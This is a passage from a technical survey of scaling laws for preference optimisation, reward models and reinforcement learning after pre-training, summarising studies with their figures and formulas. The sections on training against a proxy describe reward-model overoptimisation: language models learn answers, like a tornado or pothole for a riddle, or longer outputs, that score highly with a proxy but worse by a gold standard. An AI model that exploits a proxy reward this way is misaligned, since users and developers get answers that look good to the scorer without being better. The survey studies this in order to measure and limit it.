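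The gains in ordinary tasks have been smaller. Yan and colleagues tested Flex-DPO, which gives the rejected answer a smaller $\beta$ than the preferred one so that training suppresses it less. The share of solutions with full marks rose from 29.9 to 30.1 per cent on one set of 2,000 mathematics problems and from 80.2 to 81.2 per cent on another set of 1,072. With samples of this size, both differences could be due to chance. On poems, lowering the rejected answer's $\beta$ from 0.1 to about 0.08 helped, but lowering it further made results worse.

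Kim and colleagues instead changed the data, replacing the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the best of several answers from the reference model, as scored by a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO. After a second round with new answers from the improved model, it won 58.6 per cent. Better preferred answers could explain this gain even if displacement did not decrease.

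## Simulated-judge experiments with reward models

A developer who trains a separate reward model can measure its loss on held-out preference pairs and, later, the scores it gives the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Either measure can improve while the answers stay the same or get worse.

Human ratings are too expensive for measuring this in detail, so researchers often use a large reward model instead of human judges, as Tang and colleagues did when comparing online and offline training. Such experiments have produced regular laws that predict answer quality from KL distance, reward model size and the number of comparisons, but not from the language model's training loss.

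### Power laws in the reward model's loss

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, asked whether a reward model's loss follows a power law as pre-training loss does. Datasets labelled by hand are too small to answer this, so they used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question they took two answers with different vote totals and counted the one with more votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on one pass through these pairs, and computed the preference loss on 12 test sets from other sources:

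| Kind of test | Difference between the two answers | Effect of more training pairs on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | The rejected answer has planted errors, or is well written but off topic or incomplete | Power-law fall at all three sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | Only the preferred answer is correct, for example in coding or mathematics | Steady fall for the 72B model; weak fall on two sets for the 7B model, with rises on harder ones; no improvement for the 1.5B model |
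| Subjective (3 sets) | Website users, trained annotators or GPT-4 liked one answer better | No lasting fall at any size, and sometimes a rise |

A reward model's loss can therefore follow a scaling law, but whether it does depends on what the test pairs measure. The loss does not follow one on the subjective tests, which most resemble the judgements that preference training is meant to capture.

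Wang and colleagues suspect that style is partly responsible. Early in training, the reward model correctly ranked 82 per cent of validation pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but only 57 per cent of those in which it was shorter. With more data, accuracy rose on the second group and held steady on the first, so the model was learning not to equate length with quality. Many subjective judges favour long answers, so a reward model that stops favouring them will agree with those judges less.

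To test this, the team adjusted the results for length and formatting. The 72B model then did better than the 7B model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. More training pairs still did not lower the loss on subjective tests. Style may explain why larger models seemed no better, but it does not explain why more data didn't help.

The loss on these tests was also a poor guide to the reward model's usefulness. The team had it choose the best of 256 answers that a 7B language model wrote for each prompt. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, the 72B reward model's choices kept improving until it had seen about 10 million pairs, although its results on the subjective test sets had levelled off at about 3 million. On AlpacaEval, its choices were best at 600,000 pairs. The team points out that the judge in Arena-Hard is told to value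 concise answers, whereas the judge in AlpacaEval is only asked which answer people would prefer.

### Training against a proxy

In the second step, a language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of the answers changes during this training. The researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and used the rest to measure the proxies' validation loss.

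The team then used two methods to optimise a language model's answers against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The language model needs no further training, and the KL distance from the original answer distribution is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO.

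As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, but scored a description of a tornado highest among 100. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48).

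Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),\qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}}.$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both constants differ between the methods, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues later used the reinforcement-learning curve for direct alignment.

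For best-of-$n$, suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which are invented values. The gain is then $d - 0.2d^2$, and it peaks at $d = 2.5$, where its slope, $1 - 0.4d$, is zero. This is a KL distance of $2.5^2$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain at the peak is $2.5 - 0.2\times6.25$, or 1.25 standard deviations. The gain would fall to zero at $d = 5$, but reaching that distance would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

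Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the gold score, which simulates true quality, for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the one being optimised, so the gold score was more predictable in this experiment.

### Effects of size, data and the KL penalty

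Larger proxies were more robust. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. As in the direct-alignment version, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so small changes in $\beta$ matter. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from a KL distance of 7.4 nats to 55 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.4 to 2.5 standard deviations.

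More comparisons also helped, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the data did not help. Averaged over proxy sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. The gold score of the chosen answers also improved substantially with the extra comparisons but did not change with the extra passes.

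This suggests that a reward model's validation loss can be informative. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two proxies with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by training on more data. They compared each proxy's loss with the gold score of the answer it ranked best out of 1,000, and found what they call weak evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis resembles the finding in pre-training that models with equal loss have similar benchmark scores. The conditions were favourable, because all the proxies shared an architecture and learned from the same gold model.

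The size of the language model made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In the direct-alignment experiment on Reddit summaries, where the language model also serves as the reward model, larger models over-optimised less.

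A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. At a given KL distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score but the same gold score as runs without one. The penalty had about the same effect as early stopping. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. On average, each additional point of proxy score brings

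$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

additional points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, the answers improve by half as much as the proxy score suggests, but they never get worse.

The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data. The validation loss doesn't detect this error because it is computed on held-out pairs.

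Collecting new comparisons during training should help, since the reward model then learns about the answers the language model has started to write. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same in every round, splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$, the predicted gain rises from 1.2 with one round to 4.0 with four. This prediction follows from the formula, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

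### How far a given amount of data can go

A developer who knows how many comparisons are available would like to know how far to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller limits the gain.

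They explain the law with a simple selection problem in which every possible answer has a hidden quality drawn from a normal distribution. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. For large $N$, the best of $N$ draws is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of $N$ answers uses a KL distance of about $\log N$, so a KL distance of $K$ gives a gain of about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations.

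The chooser, however, can't see the qualities and has only the results of $M$ comparisons, some of which may be wrong. These comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The chooser has no information about the rest, so considering more of them doesn't help, and the gain can't grow faster than about $\sqrt{2\log M}$, whatever the budget.

The limit set by $K$ follows from a standard inequality relating averages to KL distance. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. This bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where each term equals $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$ and their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The full result also accounts for only some answers being relevant to each prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that some set of comparisons achieves the predicted growth up to a constant factor, even when the comparisons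 contain random errors.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more KL distance. A larger budget risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one misses some of the possible improvement.

To test the law, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. It trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It then ran best-of-$N$ selection on 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 stored answers, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any $N$. Over this range of comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.5 to 3.6, an increase of only 40 per cent for 500 times as much data.

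With consistent labels, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak scores. When random errors changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 per cent. A gain proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is less decisive. For the smallest proxy with consistent labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0, although statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with consistent labels.

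The curve shows the benefit of more varied prompts as well as of more comparisons, because the team increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Most preference datasets have only a few comparisons per prompt, and the curve could look different for them. The experiment also selected or reweighted stored answers rather than training a language model.

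The two laws are compatible. Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ formula at first rises in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, which matches the case where the budget is the limit. Their formula also describes the decline after the peak, but they found no clear rule for how its constants depend on data. Aouad and colleagues give a rule for the height of the peak, but not for how quickly answers get worse beyond it.

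### Reward-model accuracy and the quality of answers

Developers usually choose between reward models by preference accuracy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this practice with ten reward models based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each trained with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

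Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-$n$ and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounted for about 57 and 41 per cent of the variation. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak and stress that proxy reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results. The correlation could easily be lower in practice, because the reward models in this experiment differed only in their label errors, whereas published ones also differ in their data and base models.

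Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that reinforcement learning depends on reward variance, which accuracy does not measure. Reward variance is how widely the scores differ among answers that the language model is likely to write. Suppose a language model gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the slope that reinforcement learning follows is proportional to the difference in scores, so it is 50 times smaller with the second reward model.

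They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold reduction in variance raises this minimum tenfold. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

In their main experiment, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters learned from several reward models. Five came from ordinary training on different mixtures of data, and one ranked every pair correctly but had a low variance. The team put all the scores on a common scale. After one pass through the prompts, the gold score had risen much less with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. The table compares the correlations in the two experiments:

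| Experiment | Property of the reward model | Outcome | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on benchmark pairs | Share of possible gain, best-of-$n$ | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on benchmark pairs | Share of possible gain, PPO | 0.64 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Gain in gold score | −0.51 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Gain in gold score | −0.28 |
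| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | Gain in gold score | 0.83 |
| Razin and colleagues | Average of variance and accuracy | Gain in gold score | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the one that the team deliberately made both accurate and slow. They also measure gains early in training, when speed matters most, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell. Variance thus affects how fast a language model improves, and accuracy affects how much it can improve before over-optimisation sets in.

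A reward model's cross-entropy loss depends on how far apart the two scores in a pair are, which accuracy does not measure. A correctly ranked pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 has a loss of 0.68, almost the same as for guessing, while one with scores of 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.31. A low loss therefore requires clear differences in score as well as correct rankings. But the loss is measured only on the held-out pairs, and the same reward model may hardly distinguish between the answers that a particular language model writes.

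For this reason, the best reward model can differ from one language model to another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four published reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. They report that benchmark scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-$n$ sampling, but are helpful but less predictive for PPO. If the reward model and the language model come from different families, PPO can produce much worse results than expected from the benchmark score.

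Accuracy is a better guide to performance in best-of-$n$ than in reinforcement learning, because best-of-$n$ uses only the reward model's ranking of answers from a fixed language model. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-$n$. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between rewards also matters, and the answers change during training.

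*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors are harmless to reinforcement learning or even help it, and proposes accuracy metrics that count errors according to the harm they do. These metrics usually correlated better with the final language model's performance than ordinary accuracy did, but in some cases the correlation was still weak.

### Comparison with the laws of pre-training

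Preference optimisation is thus as regular as pre-training in at least some respects. Gao and colleagues extrapolated gold scores beyond the range of their data, much as others have extrapolated pre-training loss. But a pre-training law predicts the loss, and a separate step is needed to relate loss to performance. The laws for reward models predict judged quality directly from KL distance and the amount of data, without using the training loss.

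They are also less convenient, since a developer needs judged answers to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Developers can't use KL distance to compare methods. In the gold-model experiment, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, but reached a higher peak.

The reward model's validation loss is the closest counterpart to pre-training loss. It follows power laws on some tests, and weak evidence suggests that it predicts how well a proxy reward model withstands optimisation. However, it measures the performance of the reward model, not of the language model trained with it.

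### Differences between simulated and human judges

A gold reward model is more consistent than people are. It gives each answer one score, so if it scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. Raheja and Pochhi point out that human preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons, and that raters also differ in what they value. Aouad and colleagues made their labels less reliable, but with random errors centred on a single set of true scores. Such errors average out as the data grows, whereas a bias that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers, does not.

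The proxy and the gold model may also be too similar. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and they acknowledge that reward models tend to make correlated judgements. A proxy may then agree with the gold model on unusual answers more often than it would agree with people, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by using proxies and a gold model from different families.

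Gold models can also be wrong, but these experiments treat their scores as the truth by design. For the riddle about holes and water, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge" at 0.48. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between what raters choose and what they really want.

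Replacing the gold model with human raters closes only part of that gap. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that human approval is then used for both training and evaluation, so their failures are correlated. If raters overlook a certain kind of mistake when they label the data, they will probably overlook it again when they judge the trained model.

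Human votes can nevertheless differ from benchmark rankings. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with each of several reward models and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors voted on their answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench, which measures accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, tended to produce language models that people liked less. Any correlation among only the top reward models is less stable, however, because their scores differ little. Frick and colleagues also criticise the common practice of building test pairs from deliberately spoiled answers, because such answers seldom occur when a reward model is used to train a language model. Their own benchmark uses 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and answers whose correctness a program can check.

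## Experiments that follow models through several training stages

Pre-training loss predicts results after later training well when researchers vary only model size and the amount of text. It is less reliable when the learning-rate schedule or the kind of text changes. After instruction tuning, a model's validation loss can predict the outcome of reinforcement learning better than its benchmark score does.

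It is hard to study the links between training stages by comparing finished commercial models, because a new release usually differs from its predecessor in size, data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all at once. Researchers instead train many small models, vary one stage and keep the later stages the same. Any difference between the final models then comes from the stage they varied or from chance.

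### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

The loss printed during reinforcement learning doesn't measure progress, so researchers fit scaling laws to the results instead. On problems with checkable answers, a correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, which makes the average reward the same as the pass rate. In 2025, Khatri and colleagues proposed an S-shaped curve for it:

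$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the pass rate before this training, and $A$ is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of its possible gain, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises. If $R_0$ is 20 per cent, $A$ is 60 per cent and $\gamma$ is 1, the pass rate is 40 per cent at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 56 per cent with ten times that compute, and just under 60 per cent with a hundred times.

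Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a power law to the failure rate $F$, which is one minus the pass rate:

$$\log F = -k(N)\log C + b(N),\qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

They call $F$ the "test loss", but it is the share of 500 held-out mathematics problems that the model gets wrong, not a cross-entropy. The exponent $k$ describes how quickly $F$ falls as compute increases. It rises with the number of parameters $N$ towards a limit, reaching half of it at $N = N_0$. With $k = 0.1$, for example, ten times the compute would reduce $F$ from 60 to 48 per cent.

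The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. A formula fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted $k$ for the largest one, and the same kind of curve fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. But the formula doesn't give $b(N)$, the level from which a model starts, and the pass rate depends on that too. The power law also implies that enough compute would remove nearly all failures, whereas the S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling, $A$.

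The total number of training examples mattered more than the number of distinct problems. When Tan and colleagues kept the total fixed, repeating each problem up to 25 times did no visible harm, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. The gains carried over to other mathematics tests but hardly at all to programming or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A predicted pass rate on one kind of problem is therefore a poor guide to general ability.

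Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that average reward can also be hard to extrapolate. They trained agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, so the experiments involved neither language models nor pre-training. The team compared the scores of every pair of agents on the same 1,024 instances of a game, then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies most preference losses.

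The Elo rating of the best agent rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. A lead of 241 points means winning about 80 per cent of comparisons. Laws fitted to runs of $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations predicted win rates with errors of about 6 percentage points at $10^{18}$ operations and 11 points at $10^{19}$. Similar laws for the average reward extrapolated much less accurately, and in Craftax they didn't even fit the original runs. Elo ratings only compare agents with one another, so the number of tasks an agent will complete can't be predicted from them.

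### From pre-training loss to results after reinforcement learning

None of these curves account for how the starting model was made. To include this, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to play chess. In pre-training, the models learned to predict the next token in human games, with each move written as four tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from 33,000 puzzles to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In reinforcement learning, they received a reward of 1 for finding every move in a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

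The team pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. It took 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training through all three stages, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters and the same fine-tuning recipe throughout. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs were too short to reveal the ceiling of an S-shaped curve. Between its flat ends, though, such a curve is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so the team used

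$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - 20).$$

$R$ is the pass rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss on held-out games after pre-training, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens. The function $f$ gives the pass rate after $10^{20}$ operations of reinforcement learning, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. The fitted functions have the forms

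$$f(L) = 0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85L},\qquad g(N,T) = a + b\log_{10}T + c\log_{10}N.$$

According to $f$, lowering the loss from 0.60 to 0.55 raises the pass rate from 9 to 14 per cent, and lowering it to 0.50 raises the rate to 24 per cent. Gadre and colleagues used the same exponential form to relate pre-training loss to benchmark scores. In refits that each left out one model size, $b$ was between 0.016 and 0.019 and $c$ between 0.004 and 0.014. Ten times as much pre-training data therefore adds a little under 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and a tenfold increase in model size adds less.

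Pre-training loss predicted the pass rate better after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. The exponential curve explained 98 per cent of the variation after reinforcement learning and 70 per cent after fine-tuning. The method may account for part of this difference, because the pass rate after reinforcement learning is the height of a line fitted to many measurements, which reduces random errors.

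To test the law, the team left out one run at a time, refitted $f$ and $g$ to the other 35, and predicted the missing run:

| Runs left out | Source of the pre-training loss | Typical error in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | Measured | 1.0 points |
| One run at a time | Forecast from model size and data | 1.9 points |
| All 20M, 50M or 200M runs | Forecast from model size and data | 1.3 to 1.7 points |
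| All 680M runs | Forecast from model size and data | 4.8 points |

The last row is closest to the situation of a developer planning a model larger than any before, and its error is more than double the average for single runs. The law is also better at predicting a run's general level than its progress. When the law was given a forecast loss, its predictions for more than half of the runs were less accurate than a flat line at the run's own average. Many runs improved only slightly, so even a small error in the level was enough to cause this.

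Ten runs with 20-million-parameter models lasted long enough for the team to estimate their performance ceilings, which ranged from 12 to 47 per cent on a set that also included easier puzzles. Pre-training loss explained 90 per cent of this variation. At least for these tiny models, more reinforcement learning would not have made up for poor pre-training.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment in mathematics. They pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, checkpoints with a lower pre-training loss again had higher pass rates, and those that had seen more tokens improved faster. This is a weaker test than the chess experiment because all the checkpoints came from a single pre-training run. The loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so any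 quantity that changed steadily during pre-training would have predicted the results about as well.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, each puzzle has one accepted solution, and playing well doesn't depend on general knowledge or fluent prose. Almost every token in the pre-training data is part of a chess move, so a lower average loss is likely to be relevant to the puzzles. In web text, most tokens have little to do with any given benchmark. Shen and colleagues warn against using their constants as predictions for language models, and note that the trends could change above 1 billion parameters. The experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters don't show whether they do, because the researchers started from published models and had not varied the pre-training.

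### Lower pre-training loss without better results

The chess models were trained on the same data with the same method. In their work on flatness, Liu and colleagues found that when these differ, two models can reach the same pre-training loss and still perform differently after fine-tuning.

A more recent experiment changed only the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training because this reduces the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared several such schedules with one that keeps the rate constant after the warm-up. They fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. Some models also went through mid-training, an extra stage on selected high-quality text. The table compares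 the constant rate with the best of the other schedules on each measure:

| Experiment | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmark average before fine-tuning | Benchmark average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B model | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B model with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B model with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B model, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
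| 1B model, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six experiments, the constant rate gave a higher loss and lower benchmark scores before fine-tuning, but higher scores afterwards. Although the gains are small, they are more convincing than they look because each comparison is with the best of six or seven alternatives. A developer who chose a schedule by pre-training loss, or even by the base model's benchmark scores, would have been wrong each time.

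Yano and colleagues attribute the result to the flatness of the loss minimum. In the 1-billion-parameter models, lowering the learning rate made the minimum two to three times sharper, and models with sharper minima scored lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71. This evidence is weak because it comes from only seven schedules.

Part of the higher loss may also be temporary. At a high learning rate, each update is so large that the parameters keep moving around a good solution without settling. In the mid-training experiments, models of both sizes reached the lowest loss when the rate was constant in pre-training and fell during mid-training. The constant-rate models had evidently learned more than their loss at the end of pre-training suggested. Losses measured before and after the rate falls are therefore not directly comparable.

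Very long pre-training can cause a similar mismatch. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on too much text makes models harder to fine-tune, although the extra text normally lowers the pre-training loss. Qi, Nie and colleagues object in *EvoLM* (2025) that such studies often use intermediate checkpoints, saved before the learning rate has come down. They trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters from scratch and let every run complete its learning-rate schedule.

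Their results nevertheless show the same trend. After fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 8 per cent of mathematics problems by majority vote if it had trained on 20 billion tokens, 15 per cent with 80 billion, and 17 per cent with 320 billion. Reinforcement learning improved the scores but didn't change this pattern. On tasks outside mathematics, several scores fell after 160 billion tokens. Shen and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the slower fall in pre-training loss, which would bring smaller gains later but can't explain why some scores fell.

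Models with lower loss usually perform better, but in one comparison by Qi and colleagues, a larger model did worse than a smaller one even though, according to scaling laws, it should have had the lower loss. After 80 billion tokens of general pre-training and the same later stages, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 15.7 per cent of mathematics problems and a 1-billion-parameter model solved 18.0 per cent. With 160 billion tokens, the larger model solved 27.8 per cent and the smaller one 17.5 per cent. Doubling the data does not usually improve results this much, so a problem with a single training run might be responsible.

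The kind of text a model is trained on can matter more than its average loss. Qi and colleagues continued pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its scores on general benchmarks fell, but after fine-tuning it solved 19 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 6 per cent without the continued pre-training. Replacing 8 billion of the mathematical tokens with general text raised the accuracy to 21 per cent.

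In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared how adding relevant pre-training text and using a larger model affect the gain from reinforcement learning. They applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter base model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the original 50 billion considerably increased the gain on competition problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original text scored higher than the smaller model before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more. This agrees with the chess law, in which the amount of pre-training data affects the rate of improvement more than model size does.

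### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model with the best scores after supervised fine-tuning is also the best after reinforcement learning, as many developers assume. They fine-tuned models with different amounts of data, numbers of epochs and selections of examples, then trained them with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured their average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The project used more than a million GPU hours.

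More epochs of fine-tuning often raised the score after fine-tuning without improving the score after reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four epochs of fine-tuning, but its score after reinforcement learning levelled off at two. Eight epochs produced a better model than two after fine-tuning but a worse one after reinforcement learning. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, fine-tuning substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it. Models trained on the shortest solutions learned quickly but then gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on solutions of varied length.

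In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The team compared three measurements of the fine-tuned model as predictors of the final score. One was its ordinary accuracy, or pass@1. Another was its loss on held-out solutions. The third was pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and actual final scores:

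| Predictor | Llama 8B, varied epochs and amount of data | Mistral 12B, varied epochs and amount of data | Llama 8B, varied selection of examples | Mistral 12B, varied selection of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Validation loss was thus a better predictor than the benchmark score when all the models were trained on the same kind of data. It was also the most accurate single predictor of the Mistral model's final score, explaining 79 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for pass@64. But it can't be used to compare models trained on different selections of examples, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its own training data.

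In the instruction-tuning experiments, answers often improved while the validation loss rose, perhaps because the models came to put too much probability on one way of answering. This does more harm in GRPO, which needs attempts at the same problem to earn different rewards, because similar attempts tend to succeed or fail together. A rising validation loss may therefore help predict how much the answers can still improve, even if it is a poor measure of how good they are now.

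Kang and colleagues found that the loss was closely related to the further gain during reinforcement learning. They recommend discarding any model that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another candidate. They left the Qwen3 models out of the numerical comparison because those models' final scores hardly differed.

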